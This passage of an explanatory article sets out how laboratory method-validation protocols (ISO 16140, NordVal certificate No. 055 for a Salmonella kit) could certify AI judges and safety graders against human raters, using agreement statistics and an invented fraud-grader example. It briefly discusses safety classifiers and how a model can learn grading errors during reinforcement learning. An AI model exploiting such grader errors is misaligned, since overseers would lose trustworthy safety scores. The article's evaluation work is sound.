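# Validating AI judges and safety graders against human judgment with laboratory method-equivalence protocols

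## How laboratories certify a substitute test, and why AI judges raise the same problem

An AI judge is an AI model that rates or labels the outputs of other AI systems. Human reviewers used to do most of this work, but developers and researchers now give much of it to judges, which are faster and cheaper. This raises the question of whether a judge can stand in for the reviewers. Testing laboratories had formal procedures for answering this kind of question well before language models existed. A food laboratory that wants to replace a culture test lasting several days with a quicker DNA test needs evidence that the two agree on named foods, within a margin set beforehand. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes protocols for gathering that evidence in its ISO 16140 series, and certification bodies certify the tests that pass.

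### What judges do, and what depends on their verdicts

Researchers usually call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) describes it as one language model evaluating the outputs of another, typically against criteria such as correctness, relevance or instruction following. A judge here means the model together with its prompt, its settings and the rule that turns its answer into a score, because the same model can return different verdicts under a different prompt. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a checklist for documenting judges, covers much the same parts: the model's family, version and settings, the date of access, the structure of the prompt, and the calculation behind the final score. A safety grader is a judge that decides whether an output is harmful or breaks a stated policy.

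The usual motive for using AI judges, according to *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026), is to reduce the cost and variability of human evaluation, and single judges are now common in public leaderboards and companies' internal tests. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a benchmark of how models respond to requests that breach research integrity, two AI judges evaluated 21,600 replies, while three human annotators checked a sample of only 1,000.

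Developers publish safety scores computed entirely from such labels. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a harmless response rate of 94.67% on harmful requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages, against 96.34% for Claude Opus 5. For each reply, a grader had to decide whether it helped with the harm. Anthropic describes its grading as deliberately conservative, and many of the flagged replies discouraged drug use but contained procedural detail. A more lenient grader, human or machine, would have given the same model a higher score, and the gap between the two models is under two percentage points.

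OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns against comparing its scores with those in most earlier cards, because policies, graders and datasets change over time. It also attributes part of the model's improved alignment to changes in grading during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. The model can therefore learn a grading error made at that stage. Similar systems also run while people use a product. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor for restricted biology tasks and harmful outputs. When a classifier flags something, the user's request goes to a less capable model, so a false alarm leaves a legitimate biologist with less help, while a miss lets a dangerous request through.

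The evidence for using AI judges in this role is uneven. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong alignment with experts in many settings, but reliability varied a lot with the task, the rubric and the model. It concludes that judges should complement expert evaluation and that the field has yet to establish validation standards for trusting them. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found that 13 of 49 studies used no human evaluators, and the median number across all 49 was two. On safety grading, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes a growing line of research that questions whether language models are valid evaluation tools.

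### The laboratory vocabulary

A reference method is the accepted method against which a laboratory compares a new one. ISO's *Microbiology of the food chain* (2021), part 3 of the 16140 series, reserves the term for methods that are "internationally recognized and widely accepted", which in practice means published standards. The US food regulator's guidelines (FDA, 2019) add that reference methods for bacteria generally rely on culture and end in a pure isolate, a colony of the organism itself that an analyst can examine further. The counterpart for an AI judge is a documented human rating procedure.

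An alternative method is a new method submitted for validation. It has to detect or measure the same thing as the reference method for a given category of products. ISO applies the term to the entire test procedure, including every ingredient it needs, so a manufacturer cannot validate a chemical without specifying the incubation time. Defining an AI judge as the model, prompt, settings and scoring rule together follows the same logic.

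ISO distinguishes validation from verification. Validation establishes how a method performs and provides objective evidence that it meets the requirements of "a specified intended use". It normally consists of a study in one laboratory followed by a trial across several. A laboratory that wants to use a validated method then verifies it by showing that it can achieve the expected performance itself. If only one laboratory has validated a method, the results apply only to that laboratory, and no other laboratory can verify them. Many published checks of AI judges resemble this single-laboratory case because they use one team's prompts and annotators and one set of replies.

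Intended use matters as much for AI judges as for test kits. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) argues that a judge's overall accuracy does not show whether it can compare two prompts fairly, because its errors may affect one prompt's outputs more than the other's. The paper therefore defines validity for a specific outcome, pair of prompts, target population and sampling plan. A judge could be accurate enough to estimate how often a chatbot misbehaves but still misidentify the better of two versions.

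Two further terms, sensitivity and specificity, describe how a yes-or-no test performs. Suppose a laboratory knows that 40 of its 100 minced beef samples contain *Salmonella*. If a test kit gives a positive result on 38 of the 40 contaminated samples, its sensitivity, the share of true cases it finds, is 95%. If it gives a negative result on 54 of the 60 clean samples, its specificity, the share of clean samples it correctly passes, is 90%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies both definitions to AI judges, with the human label in place of the known contamination status.

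A false negative rate should be a share of the unsafe responses and a false positive rate a share of the safe ones, but papers on AI judges do not always calculate them that way. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a study of how the time frame and language of a request affect model safety, compared its safety grader with two experts on 270 responses. It reports a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7%, which correspond to 26 misses and 10 false alarms out of all 270 responses. The paper also reports that 94.4% of the grader's "unsafe" verdicts were correct, so 10 false alarms imply about 179 such verdicts, of which about 169 were correct. Adding the 26 misses gives about 195 unsafe responses and leaves about 75 safe ones. The grader therefore missed roughly 13% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged roughly 13% of the safe ones, which is hard to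 reconcile with the paper's comment that it is "rarely too strict".

### One certificate: NordVal No. 055

Certificate No. 055 is an example of a complete validation record. NordVal International (2023), a Nordic certification body, issued it for a Hygiena Diagnostics kit for detecting *Salmonella* and two types of it, Enteritidis and Typhimurium. The user incubates the sample in a nutrient broth for 16 to 20 hours, extracts DNA, and runs a polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies selected stretches of DNA until there is enough for an instrument to detect. The reference method for detection is ISO 6579-1, the standard culture method. Campden BRI, a food research organisation in England, ran the validation study.

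The certificate covers only raw and ready-to-cook meat, raw and ready-to-cook poultry, and environmental samples such as dust, process water and surface swabs. Under ISO's rule, a manufacturer that tests at least five food categories may claim a "broad range of foods", meaning all 15 categories on ISO's list. A manufacturer that tests fewer may claim only the categories in its study. A chocolate factory can therefore rely on No. 055 for dust or surface samples from its premises but not for the chocolate itself, even if the kit works well on chocolate.

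The study also checked inclusivity, the ability to detect all the relevant variants of the target. The kit detected all 75 *Salmonella* strains, and its tests for Enteritidis and Typhimurium each detected all 25 strains of their type. To check exclusivity, the ability to reject non-targets that closely resemble the target, the study ran the kit on 30 strains of other bacteria, and all 30 correctly tested negative. These panel sizes are in line with FDA practice, which asks for 50 target and 30 non-target strains.

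A pure strain in a laboratory dish is an easy case, so the study then compared the two methods in food. Each of the three categories had three types of sample, and the laboratory tested ten contaminated and ten clean samples of each type, 180 in all for each target. The contaminated samples mostly carried one to five colony-forming units (CFU), roughly the number of living cells able to grow into a colony. The kit and the culture method agreed on every sample for Enteritidis and Typhimurium. For *Salmonella* in general, the kit gave one false positive, from a surface sample, and otherwise agreed with the culture method.

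This was a paired comparison, in which both methods share the first enrichment step, according to the trade magazine Food Quality & Safety. If the culture method finds *Salmonella* in the shared broth, the bacterium was there, and a negative result from the kit is a miss. In an unpaired study, each method receives its own portion of the food. When contamination is very low, one portion may contain a cell and the other none, so even two perfect methods could disagree.

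The laboratory then measured how little contamination each method can detect, using the LOD50, the contamination level at which a method gives a positive result half the time. The relative level of detection (RLOD) is the kit's LOD50 divided by the culture method's. The laboratory tested 20 samples per food at a very low dose, where some results should be negative, plus a few blanks and a few samples at a higher dose. For a paired study the RLOD may not exceed 1.5, so the kit can pass even if it needs up to one and a half times as much contamination as the culture method.

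ISO's *Microbiology of the food chain* (2016), the vocabulary of the series, uses the term "acceptability limit" for the largest acceptable difference from the reference, more generally called an equivalence margin. According to Food Quality & Safety, the margins are based on earlier validation studies and expert opinion rather than a statistical formula, and they replaced a significance test that had missed differences many microbiologists considered important. A field without earlier studies would need another basis for its margin.

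The evidence so far came from one laboratory. In the interlaboratory trial, each participant received 24 samples of cooked sliced chicken, each weighing 25 grams: eight without *Salmonella*, eight with a target dose of 2.4 CFU and eight with 8 CFU. NordVal International reports 14 laboratories in six countries, but its breakdown lists ten laboratories with one participant and two with two, which makes 14 participants in 12 laboratories. The organisers removed two sets of results because they had too little data for the reference method, and two more because blank samples tested positive, a sign of possible cross-contamination. That left ten sets, the minimum that FDA asks for in a multi-laboratory study. The RLOD for these ten was 1.0 for *Salmonella* in general and 1.1 for Enteritidis, after a confirmation step that cleared several false alarms by the kit.

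NordVal's verdict was "comparable performance" to the reference method for the named foods. According to NMKL, the Nordic-Baltic food analysis organisation to which NordVal belongs, laboratories can use NordVal-certified methods under the EU regulation on microbiological limits in food. The 2023 version of the certificate was valid until 31 December 2025, and NMKL's *Renewed* (2025) announced an extension to 31 December 2027. Other certificates have lapsed. One, for a *Campylobacter* kit, expired in December 2023, and NMKL's *NordVal International* lists the kit as discontinued. A change to the product can end a validation sooner. ISO's *Microbiology of the food chain* (2024), an amendment to the protocol for alternative methods, calls for a new validation study after a major technical change.

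### From kit to judge

Most parts of the certificate have a fairly obvious counterpart for a judge.

| Part of the validation | *Salmonella* kit | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reference method | Culture method | Documented human rating procedure |
| Alternative method | Kit with its enrichment, extraction and PCR steps | Model with its prompt, settings and scoring rule |
| Target strain | Enteritidis, Typhimurium and other *Salmonella* | Type of harmful content |
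| Non-target strain | Other bacteria that might trigger the kit | Harmless content that resembles the target |
| Food matrix | Meat, poultry, environmental samples | Language and format |
| Laboratory | Participant in the trial | Evaluation team |
| Reagent lot | Batch of the kit | Model version |
| Expiry date | 31 December 2027 | Date or change that triggers requalification |

Treating languages like food categories has some support in practice. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a test of model safety in Indian languages, compared its judge with human annotators separately for each language. On the safe-or-unsafe decision, Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect) was 0.84 for Hindi, 0.84 for Bengali and 0.81 for Marathi. Under ISO's rule for small studies, these results would validate the judge for only those three languages. Food microbiologists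 can generalize from five food categories to fifteen, but there is no agreed list of languages and formats that would support a similar generalization for judges.

The match between reagent lot and model version is looser. A manufacturer tries to make each batch of a kit the same as the last, and NordVal notes that this kit's production meets the ISO 9001 quality standard. A developer usually releases a new model version because it behaves differently. Updating the model inside a judge may therefore be more like a major technical change than a new batch, even when the prompt stays the same.

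Some researchers have started to borrow from laboratory practice, though more from diagnostic medicine than from food testing. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a study of clinical chatbots, treats its AI judge as an "index test", the medical term for a test under evaluation. The reference standard was the majority view of three physicians, who saw each case and response but not the model's name or the judge's label. A second AI judge, from another developer, scored the same outputs. The study also documented its exclusion of one physician's unreliable answer sheet, much as NordVal lists the four sets of results that its trial dropped.

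### An invented fraud grader

To illustrate the steps with an invented case, a company runs a general-purpose chatbot and wants a safety grader that labels each reply by whether it gives usable help with consumer fraud, meaning tricking members of the public out of money or account details. Examples include fake web shops, messages made to look like they come from a bank, and rental listings for nonexistent flats. A reply counts as usable help if someone could act on it, for instance because it contains a scam message ready to send. An explanation of how to recognise such a message does not count.

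The human reference is a panel of three trained reviewers. Each reads the user's request and the chatbot's reply, applies the same written instructions as the grader, and decides without seeing the grader's label or the other reviewers' answers. The majority view becomes the panel's label. Real studies have used similar panels. In *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), three experienced annotators asked, among other things, whether a response gave "actionable support" for prohibited behaviour. In *SciIntBench*, three annotators used the same rubric as the two AI judges, which agreed with the annotators' majority label in 90.8% and 91.5% of the cases compared.

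All figures for the fraud grader are invented. In a first trial, the company collects 200 replies, and the panel finds usable help in 50 of them. The grader flags 45 of those 50, a sensitivity of 90%, and also flags 6 of the other 150, a specificity of 96%. It flags 51 replies in total, almost the same as the panel's 50, but 11 of its 200 labels are wrong. A company that only wants to know how often its chatbot helps fraudsters might accept this grader. If the grader also decides which replies reach users, it lets through five harmful replies and blocks six harmless ones.

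Much of the protocol that a body like NordVal uses to certify a test would need little change for this grader. The company can name a scope, test varied frauds and harmless lookalikes separately, set an equivalence margin before it sees any data, have other teams repeat the trial, and put an end date on the result. Text is easier to work with than meat in one respect. Two portions of the same meat sample may not both contain the bacterium, but the panel and the grader can read exactly the same reply, so every comparison is paired.

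Other parts of the protocol depend on what bacteria are like. A *Salmonella* cell is either in the sample or not, whatever the analyst thinks, and a culture can produce the organism for inspection. A laboratory can also add a known dose to clean food and count the strains it has tested. But whether a reply gives usable help with fraud is a matter of human judgment, so when the panel splits two to one, there is no physical evidence to settle the question. Even trained people disagree. The two experts who checked the grader in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reached a kappa of only 0.69 with each other. ISO's *Microbiology of the food chain* (2016), the protocol behind certificate No. 055, applies in particular to bacteria and fungi, and leaves even other organisms to case-by-case decisions. To apply it to text and human opinion, we have to ask whether each step would still work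 if the reference were three people reading a chatbot's reply.

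## Fixing the claim and building the human reference

Before the company with the fraud grader collects any data, it has to write down what the grader detects, what decision its labels will support, which material the claim covers and exactly which version of the grader it is testing. It also has to decide who the human reviewers are and how their answers will be combined into one label. If it leaves any of this open, it can decide after seeing the results, and may unknowingly choose whatever makes the grader look better.

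### The written claim

The property needs a definition that different readers would apply in the same way. Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, had a model write "clear" and "vague" passages in the style of a bank's annual report, then label them. When the instructions left "clear" undefined, its labels matched the requested type 65% of the time. The model passed Hansen's 90% threshold once the instructions defined a clear passage as objective, explicit and open to one interpretation. "Harmful" is at least as vague as "clear", so the fraud grader is instructed to judge whether someone could act on the reply.

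The claim must also name the decision, because the fraud grader's first trial might satisfy a company that only wants to estimate how often its chatbot helps fraudsters, but not one that uses the grader to withhold replies. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) use a different measure for each purpose in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. For filtering, where the judge decides which outputs to allow, they count how often it makes the same decision as the human raters. For estimating prevalence, they subtract the share of outputs that the humans flag from the share that the judge flags.

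The scope of a claim about a judge depends on the languages, formats and topics tested. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined judges that rate short summaries of computer code. On its scale, 0 means that a judge is as far from the human ratings as random scoring would be, and 1 means that it is as close as the humans are to one another. When rating conciseness, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.315 on Python summaries and −0.324 on Java summaries. A team that had tested only Python but made a claim about code summaries in general would have been badly wrong about Java.

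The scope should also state how long the texts are. ISO treats a food test validated on a 375-gram portion as valid for smaller portions if the dilution ratio, incubation time and temperature stay the same. A similar rule for text would let a study of 800-word replies cover shorter replies but not a 30-page document. But the rule is less safe for text, because a one-line reply can be hard to judge without the conversation before it.

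A written claim for the fraud grader might look like this:

| Entry | What the company writes down |
|---|---|
| Property | The reply gives usable help with consumer fraud, as defined in version 1 of the instructions |
| Decision | Withhold flagged replies from users |
| Languages | English and Spanish |
| Format | Single text replies of up to 800 words, read together with the user's request |
| Topics | Fake shops, messages imitating a bank, false rental listings |
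| Judge | Dated model version, full prompt, sampling settings, parser, threshold |
| Human reference | Trained reviewers, same instructions, independent ratings, majority label |
| Equivalence margin | The grader misses at most 15% of the replies that the panel labels as usable help |

### The exact judge

ISO defines an alternative method as an entire "test procedure and reaction system" with ingredients "whether material or otherwise", which can include software. For a judge, the ingredients are the model version, prompt, sampling settings, parser and threshold. Hansen likewise treats the model and prompt as a single entity, because a prompt may work differently with different models.

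Sampling settings control the amount of randomness in the model's answer. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, measured how much a judge's ratings of the same text vary between runs across several text-generation tasks. The specification therefore has to fix the sampling settings, the number of runs per reply, and the rule for combining results that differ. He and colleagues averaged three runs in some tests, but they left the sampling settings at the provider's defaults, which the provider can change.

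The parser, the program that extracts the label from the judge's answer, needs a rule for answers that contain no label, for instance because the model refused to discuss the scam. Counting those answers as safe, counting them as harmful or dropping them could give three different miss rates. If the judge returns a score, the company also needs a threshold. For a fraud grader that scores replies from 0 to 10, it has to decide whether a 6 is enough to withhold a reply. Guerdan and colleagues call this threshold a policy determination, and the company should set it before it knows which threshold agrees best with the panel.

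*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) gives a specification close to what a laboratory would expect. Each model read the question, the official grading rules, a model answer and the candidate's answer in one pass, with the randomness setting at zero. It had no search tools or worked examples, and had to return a grade category, a score within that category's range and a written justification in a fixed format.

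### Choosing the reviewers and combining their ratings

ISO requires the laboratory that organises a validation study to be competent in both methods, for example through accreditation for the reference method and documented training for the new one. A team that knows its AI judge thoroughly but has never run a human rating study would be competent only in the new method.

The expertise reviewers need depends on the property. For essays from the Thai bar examination, Akarajaradwong and colleagues used three practising lawyers who had marked the exam before. The code studies that He and colleagues reanalysed relied on volunteers and students. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, recruited 151 people through Prolific and gave them two practice items with feedback. Online recruitment is cheap, but Hansen cites an estimate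 that 33–46% of crowd workers use language models for their tasks. If the fraud reviewers did that, the company would be comparing one language model with another.

Reviewers also should not know where a reply came from. In the Thai study, 42 human candidates and eight language models answered the same three questions. The team copied the models' answers into ordinary exam booklets and shuffled all the booklets. The examiners did not know that any candidate was a model. The fraud reviewers should not see which version of the chatbot wrote a reply, since they may be more lenient with the one their employer is about to release.

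Each reviewer should rate alone before any discussion. Once people have talked, their agreement partly reflects who argued most confidently. The Thai examiners who marked an answer second or third could not see the earlier marks. They also had no joint practice round, because the researchers wanted to measure how much examiners differ without one. The company has a different aim, so it would do better to train its reviewers together on practice replies that it leaves out of the study.

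One rating per reply is rarely enough. In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues found that an allow-or-suppress decision based on a single rater differed from the whole rater population's decision on 30% of items. Going from one rating to three improved the choice of judge more than any other change they tried. Some checks need larger panels. To compare one reviewer with the combined view of the others, He and colleagues recommend at least four raters, and their check with two separate groups needs six. The fraud panel of three can supply labels, but the company needs more reviewers on at least a subset of replies to find out how good those labels are.

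The company then has three ways to turn several ratings into a reference:

- **Majority vote** gives one label per reply, which is what sensitivity and specificity require, and it removes the occasional slip. It also treats a reply that split the panel two to one exactly like a unanimous one.
- **Expert adjudication** suits criteria with a right answer that most reviewers could miss, such as whether a described payment trick would work. Its drawback is that a single expert's reading becomes the truth.
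- **The full distribution** keeps the split, so the company can check whether the grader is also less certain where people disagree. This takes more ratings per reply, and the grader has to return a probability or run several times.

For a grader that withholds replies, a majority label is the practical choice, because each reply either reaches the user or does not. The company should still store every individual rating, because it needs the ratings to measure the panel's stability and cannot recover them from the majority labels.

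### Measuring agreement with kappa and alpha

Two reviewers who both call nearly everything harmless will agree most of the time, whatever they read. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement between two raters with the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the fraud grader's first trial, the grader and the panel agreed on 189 of 200 replies, or 94.5%. The panel flagged 25% of the replies and the grader 25.5%, so they would agree on about 62% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.945 − 0.6225) / (1 − 0.6225), or about 0.85. On scales with several steps, researchers often use weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

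Krippendorff's alpha measures disagreement instead, and it works for any number of raters, even if some of them skipped items:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A negative value means the raters disagree more than chance would predict. Like weighted kappa, alpha can weight disagreements by size.

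Both measures depend on the mix of items. Suppose two reviewers each flag 2 of 200 replies, with one flagged reply in common. They agree on 99% of the replies, but kappa is only 0.49 because they would agree on 98% by chance. In He and colleagues' data, Claude Opus 4.8 had an alpha of −0.03 with the human label on 85 items where the human raters were unanimous, partly because the scores were unevenly spread. A low value can therefore come from a lopsided sample as well as from poor judgment, and a fixed pass mark for alpha would not distinguish between them.

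### When more than one label is defensible

Unlike a standardised culture method, a human panel does not have a known performance. Reviewers can misread a reply, but they can also disagree because the criterion allows more than one answer. For example, a user might ask the chatbot to polish a message requesting a deposit on a flat, with nothing to show whether the flat exists. One careful reviewer may see a scam message ready to send, while another sees an ordinary letter.

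*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where more than one label seems reasonable to a rater. Most studies handle these cases badly because they use forced choice, which makes the rater pick a single label. The alternative is to ask for a response set, meaning every label the rater would accept.

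In the earlier version, Guerdan and colleagues describe how forced choice loses information. Each rater starts with a set of labels that they would accept on a careful reading. Inattention may alter that set, and the form then reduces it to one label. They write this as O = F(Eθ), where θ is the distribution of the original sets across raters, E adds the errors, F turns sets into single choices, and O is what the researcher sees. They prove that even without errors, the researcher can recover θ from O only if the form offers an option for every possible set.

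Forced choice can hide whether reviewers disagree or find both labels defensible. In one fraud case, every reviewer finds both "usable help" and "no usable help" defensible for the reply, and half happen to pick each. In another, half the reviewers are sure the reply is usable help and half are sure it is not. Forced choice records an even split in both cases, even though every reviewer would accept "usable help" for the first reply and only half would for the second.

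A validation study can mislead when people and models resolve doubt in opposite directions. If the reviewers pass ambiguous replies and the grader flags them, the study counts each one as a grader error, even though the reviewers and the grader both find either label reasonable. Another grader that shares the reviewers' habit but understands fraud less well could score higher.

Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters, using nine commercial models on 11 real rating tasks. They selected one judge by the usual forced-choice agreement and another by agreement on response sets, then compared their performance in use. The judge selected the usual way performed up to 31% worse, though the difference may be much smaller on some tasks.

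Their earlier version shows the problem on a set of online comments. The available data merge "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one category. Nobody knows how many of the raters in that category would also have accepted "toxic", so the researchers tried several assumptions. If the share was 20%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the same filtering decision as the human raters on 68% of comments, and Mistral Small did on 52%. At 40%, Sonnet's agreement fell to 42% and Mistral Small's rose to 100%. The comments and the models' ratings were the same in both cases, and the available labels aren't enough to tell which assumption is right.

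This is easy to fix before the company collects labels. It can add a third option to the form, "either label is defensible", and decide in advance how to count it. For example, it might count a reply as usable help whenever at least half of the reviewers would accept that label. In the Guerdan team's simulations, one rating per item on a form with the extra option worked as well as three ratings per item on a form without it.

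### Comparing the judge with a human on contested cases

Studies sometimes report that a judge agrees with the panel more closely than the panel's members agree with one another. He et al. examined how such results arise, using three sets of human ratings: 1,163 code summaries with three raters each, 400 commit messages (the notes programmers attach to a change) with six, and 124 code snippets with nine. They grouped the items by how much the raters agreed and compared the judge with the humans in three ways, each time subtracting the judge's alpha from the humans', so a negative gap favours the judge.

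The table shows GPT-4's results on the 200 commit messages whose raters disagreed most about how well the message explained the reason for the change. The study's gaps are based on unrounded values.

| Comparison | Human figure | Judge figure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | Agreement among the six raters: 0.40 | GPT-4 with the panel's median: 0.63 | −0.24 |
| Matched gap | Each rater with the median of the other five: 0.57 | GPT-4 with the panel's median: 0.63 | −0.06 |
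| Pairwise gap | Average for two raters: 0.39 | Average for GPT-4 and one rater: 0.46 | −0.07 |

The raw gap is an unfair comparison because it measures GPT-4's agreement with the human median but the humans' agreement with one another. A median smooths out the quirks of individual raters, so it is easier to agree with than a single person. The matched gap compares each human with a median too, and most of GPT-4's lead disappears. The remaining lead is too small to distinguish from chance. The pairwise gap, which uses no median, shows a small but statistically significant lead for GPT-4 on these messages.

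Even a matched comparison can mislead if the researcher selects the contested items with the same ratings used to measure agreement. Suppose the company selects the replies that reviewers 1 and 2 labeled oppositely. Their agreement with each other on those replies is zero by construction. Reviewer 3 has to side with one of them every time, and so agrees with each of them half the time on average. Reviewer 3 therefore looks better than the other two without having any special skill, and a grader would get the same advantage.

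He and colleagues found this effect in the code summaries. On the most contested summaries, GPT-4-turbo beat the matched human baseline by 0.43 in judging whether a summary covered the content. They then put a human rater in the judge's place and used the other two raters' disagreement to identify contested summaries. The human "judge" led by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries.

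Over all items, humans led in all nine pairwise comparisons, by 0.04 to 0.31, and only the lead on code readability was small enough to be due to chance. Newer models did not change the results much. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each beat the original study's judge in at most four of the nine comparisons. These figures come from software engineering, and results for safety labels may differ, but the two statistical problems would arise with any panel.

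### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

Models that agree with each other more than human raters do are not necessarily better raters. The Thai bar-exam study shows the risk of assuming they are. Its three examiners marked the same 15 answers, five for each question, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their alpha was 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.71. Three models, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, reached 0.77 on the same answers.

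Nearly all of the difference came from one question, about when a company is bound by a director who exceeded their authority. On the other two questions combined, examiners and models both had an alpha of 0.75. On this one, the examiners' alpha was −0.34 and the models' was 0.68. In three of the five answers, the candidate reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decides the case. The official rules do not specify how to grade such answers. Examiner A treated the reasoning as unusable and gave 1, 1 and 2 points, while B and C gave between 6 and 8. All three models noted the missing section every time but still gave between 5.5 and 7.

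The researchers then extended the test to 26 models. On the three disputed answers, 22 of them scored in or near the range of B and C, three scored between that range and A, and one small model, GPT-5.4 Nano, came close to A without consistently matching A's marks. The models' high alpha therefore shows that they share the majority's reading of the rules, but A might still be right. Choosing a judge by its agreement with the panel, which is the usual method, would also reject any model that read the rules as A did. Because this evidence comes from only three answers and one dissenting examiner, it illustrates how the problem arises but can't show how common it is.

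Agreement between judges cannot reveal an error they all share. Suppose each judge's score is the sum of the correct score, an error common to all the judges, and an error of its own. When we subtract one judge's score from another's, the correct score and the shared error cancel out, so how closely the judges agree depends only on their individual errors.

Contreras found a possible shared error of this kind when three AI judges and the 151 human raters assessed the behaviour of 25 models. The judges' ratings of wordiness correlated at 0.87 with the models' actual word counts, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. People seem to mean more than length by "wordy", so adding more judges that rate wordiness by length would raise agreement among the judges without bringing their ratings closer to the human ones.

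### When the human reference is too unstable

A sensible rule is to test the human reviewers the same way before testing the grader. The company asks six qualified reviewers to label the same replies, then compares each reviewer's labels with the majority of the other five. If the typical reviewer fails the equivalence margin set for the grader, the panel's labels are too inconsistent to serve as a reference. The fraud grader, for example, may miss at most 15% of the replies that the panel labels as usable help. If reviewers miss 22% of the replies their colleagues label that way, a grader that misses 20% may be as good as a trained person, and one that misses 10% may have done so by chance. The company could widen the margin to allow for some noise in the reference, but it would have to justify the change by what its users can tolerate.

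The panel's agreement should also be clearly better than chance in each language and for each criterion. If the 95% confidence interval for the reviewers' alpha includes zero, the company cannot rule out that their labels are mostly noise. The Thai panel fails this check on its 15 answers. The readability ratings in He and colleagues' study also fail it in effect, because a random scorer was only about a fifth farther from the raters than the raters were from one another. The scores of the 16 judges tested there overlapped too widely to rank them.

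A company can often repair a failed panel by finding the passage in the instructions that divides the reviewers, rewriting it, and repeating the exercise on fresh replies. In the Thai case, a single sentence on missing citations might be enough, since alpha among the examiners was 0.73 on the 12 undisputed answers. If no wording helps, the company can narrow the claim, but only with a boundary it can check in the text itself, such as "replies to users who state their purpose". Dropping the replies that divided the reviewers would leave an easy test, and the grader would still have to score similarly difficult replies in use. He et al. advise keeping contested items for human review, which is reasonable but hard to do, because the company does not know which new replies are contested until several people have read them.

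### Validating without human labels

Food laboratories do not always need a reference method for validation. Part 4 of the ISO series, which covers validation within one laboratory, allows a study without one, and part 5 allows the same for methods that measure quantities.

Hansen proposes a way to do this for language models. A model labels a text, for example as negative in tone, and then writes new texts from that label. If the new texts resemble the original closely enough, the label passes. A second program measures the resemblance by turning each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. To guard against circular reasoning, two conditions must be met first. The model has to recover the right label from texts it wrote itself, and texts written for different labels have to be distinguishable.

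On sentences from financial news, 82% of the model's labels passed this test where the human annotators had agreed and 68% passed where they had not. The model's labels matched the human labels 92% and 65% of the time, respectively. Whenever they differed, the humans had chosen "neutral", and the test often supported the model's label. Hansen argues that the model picked up economic meaning that the annotators missed. That is possible, since people get tired and inconsistent, but the test cannot establish it unless someone decides what the sentences mean.

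The method would also pass a model that mislabels texts and makes the corresponding mistake when writing them, which Hansen acknowledges but considers unlikely. A milder version of this problem seems quite plausible for safety. If a model wrongly regards polite investment pitches as harmless, it will label them harmless and also produce them when asked for harmless examples, so both halves of the test will match.

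For the fraud grader, a more basic obstacle is that the model may refuse to write the working scam messages the test requires. Hansen notes that a model may recognise hate speech correctly and still refuse to generate it. The company could still use the first preliminary check for labels that the model will write examples of. If the model cannot identify a label in its own examples, the label probably needs a better definition, and it is cheaper to find that out before paying six reviewers.

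## Testing the judge on varied targets and harmless lookalikes

Once the company has written its claim and checked its reviewers, it can start testing the fraud grader. Laboratories begin with easy material, testing a kit's inclusivity and exclusivity on pure cultures without any food. If the kit misses a strain in pure culture, it is unlikely to find that strain in minced beef. For a grader, the easy material is a set of replies that clearly do or clearly don't give usable help with fraud, and the main difficulty is making that set varied enough.

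### How laboratories choose their strains

The usual minimum is 50 target strains and 30 non-target strains. STWG (2006), a working group of the methods association AOAC, describes both numbers as AOAC practice and does not derive them from a statistical goal. NMKL's *NordVal International Protocol No. 1* (2026) uses the same numbers for methods that count a particular microorganism. For *Salmonella*, FDA asks for 100 serotypes, which are varieties with different surface molecules, so the 75 strains tested for certificate No. 055 would not meet FDA's guidelines.

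The choice of strains matters at least as much as the number. Target strains should cover the genetic and biochemical range of the group, and FDA also considers how dangerous and how common each strain is. Non-target strains should be close relatives of the target, because those are most likely to cause false positives. STWG adds that laboratories grow non-target strains in a broth that does not inhibit them, to create a worst case. Target strains get an easier test because FDA's guidelines set their level at 10 to 100 times the kit's LOD50.

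NMKL requires enough biochemical, serological or genetic information to identify each strain. The laboratory must also know where the strain came from and keep it in a collection for future tests. Strains from food or food factories are preferable to strains from patients.

The choice of strains for the panel also depends on how the kit works. An antibody test detects a protein, so it can miss a strain that carries the right gene but produces too little of the protein. A DNA test doesn't need the protein, but it could miss a strain with a change in the stretch of DNA that the test copies. A panel that challenges one kit may therefore be easy for the other.

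### What a clean result proves

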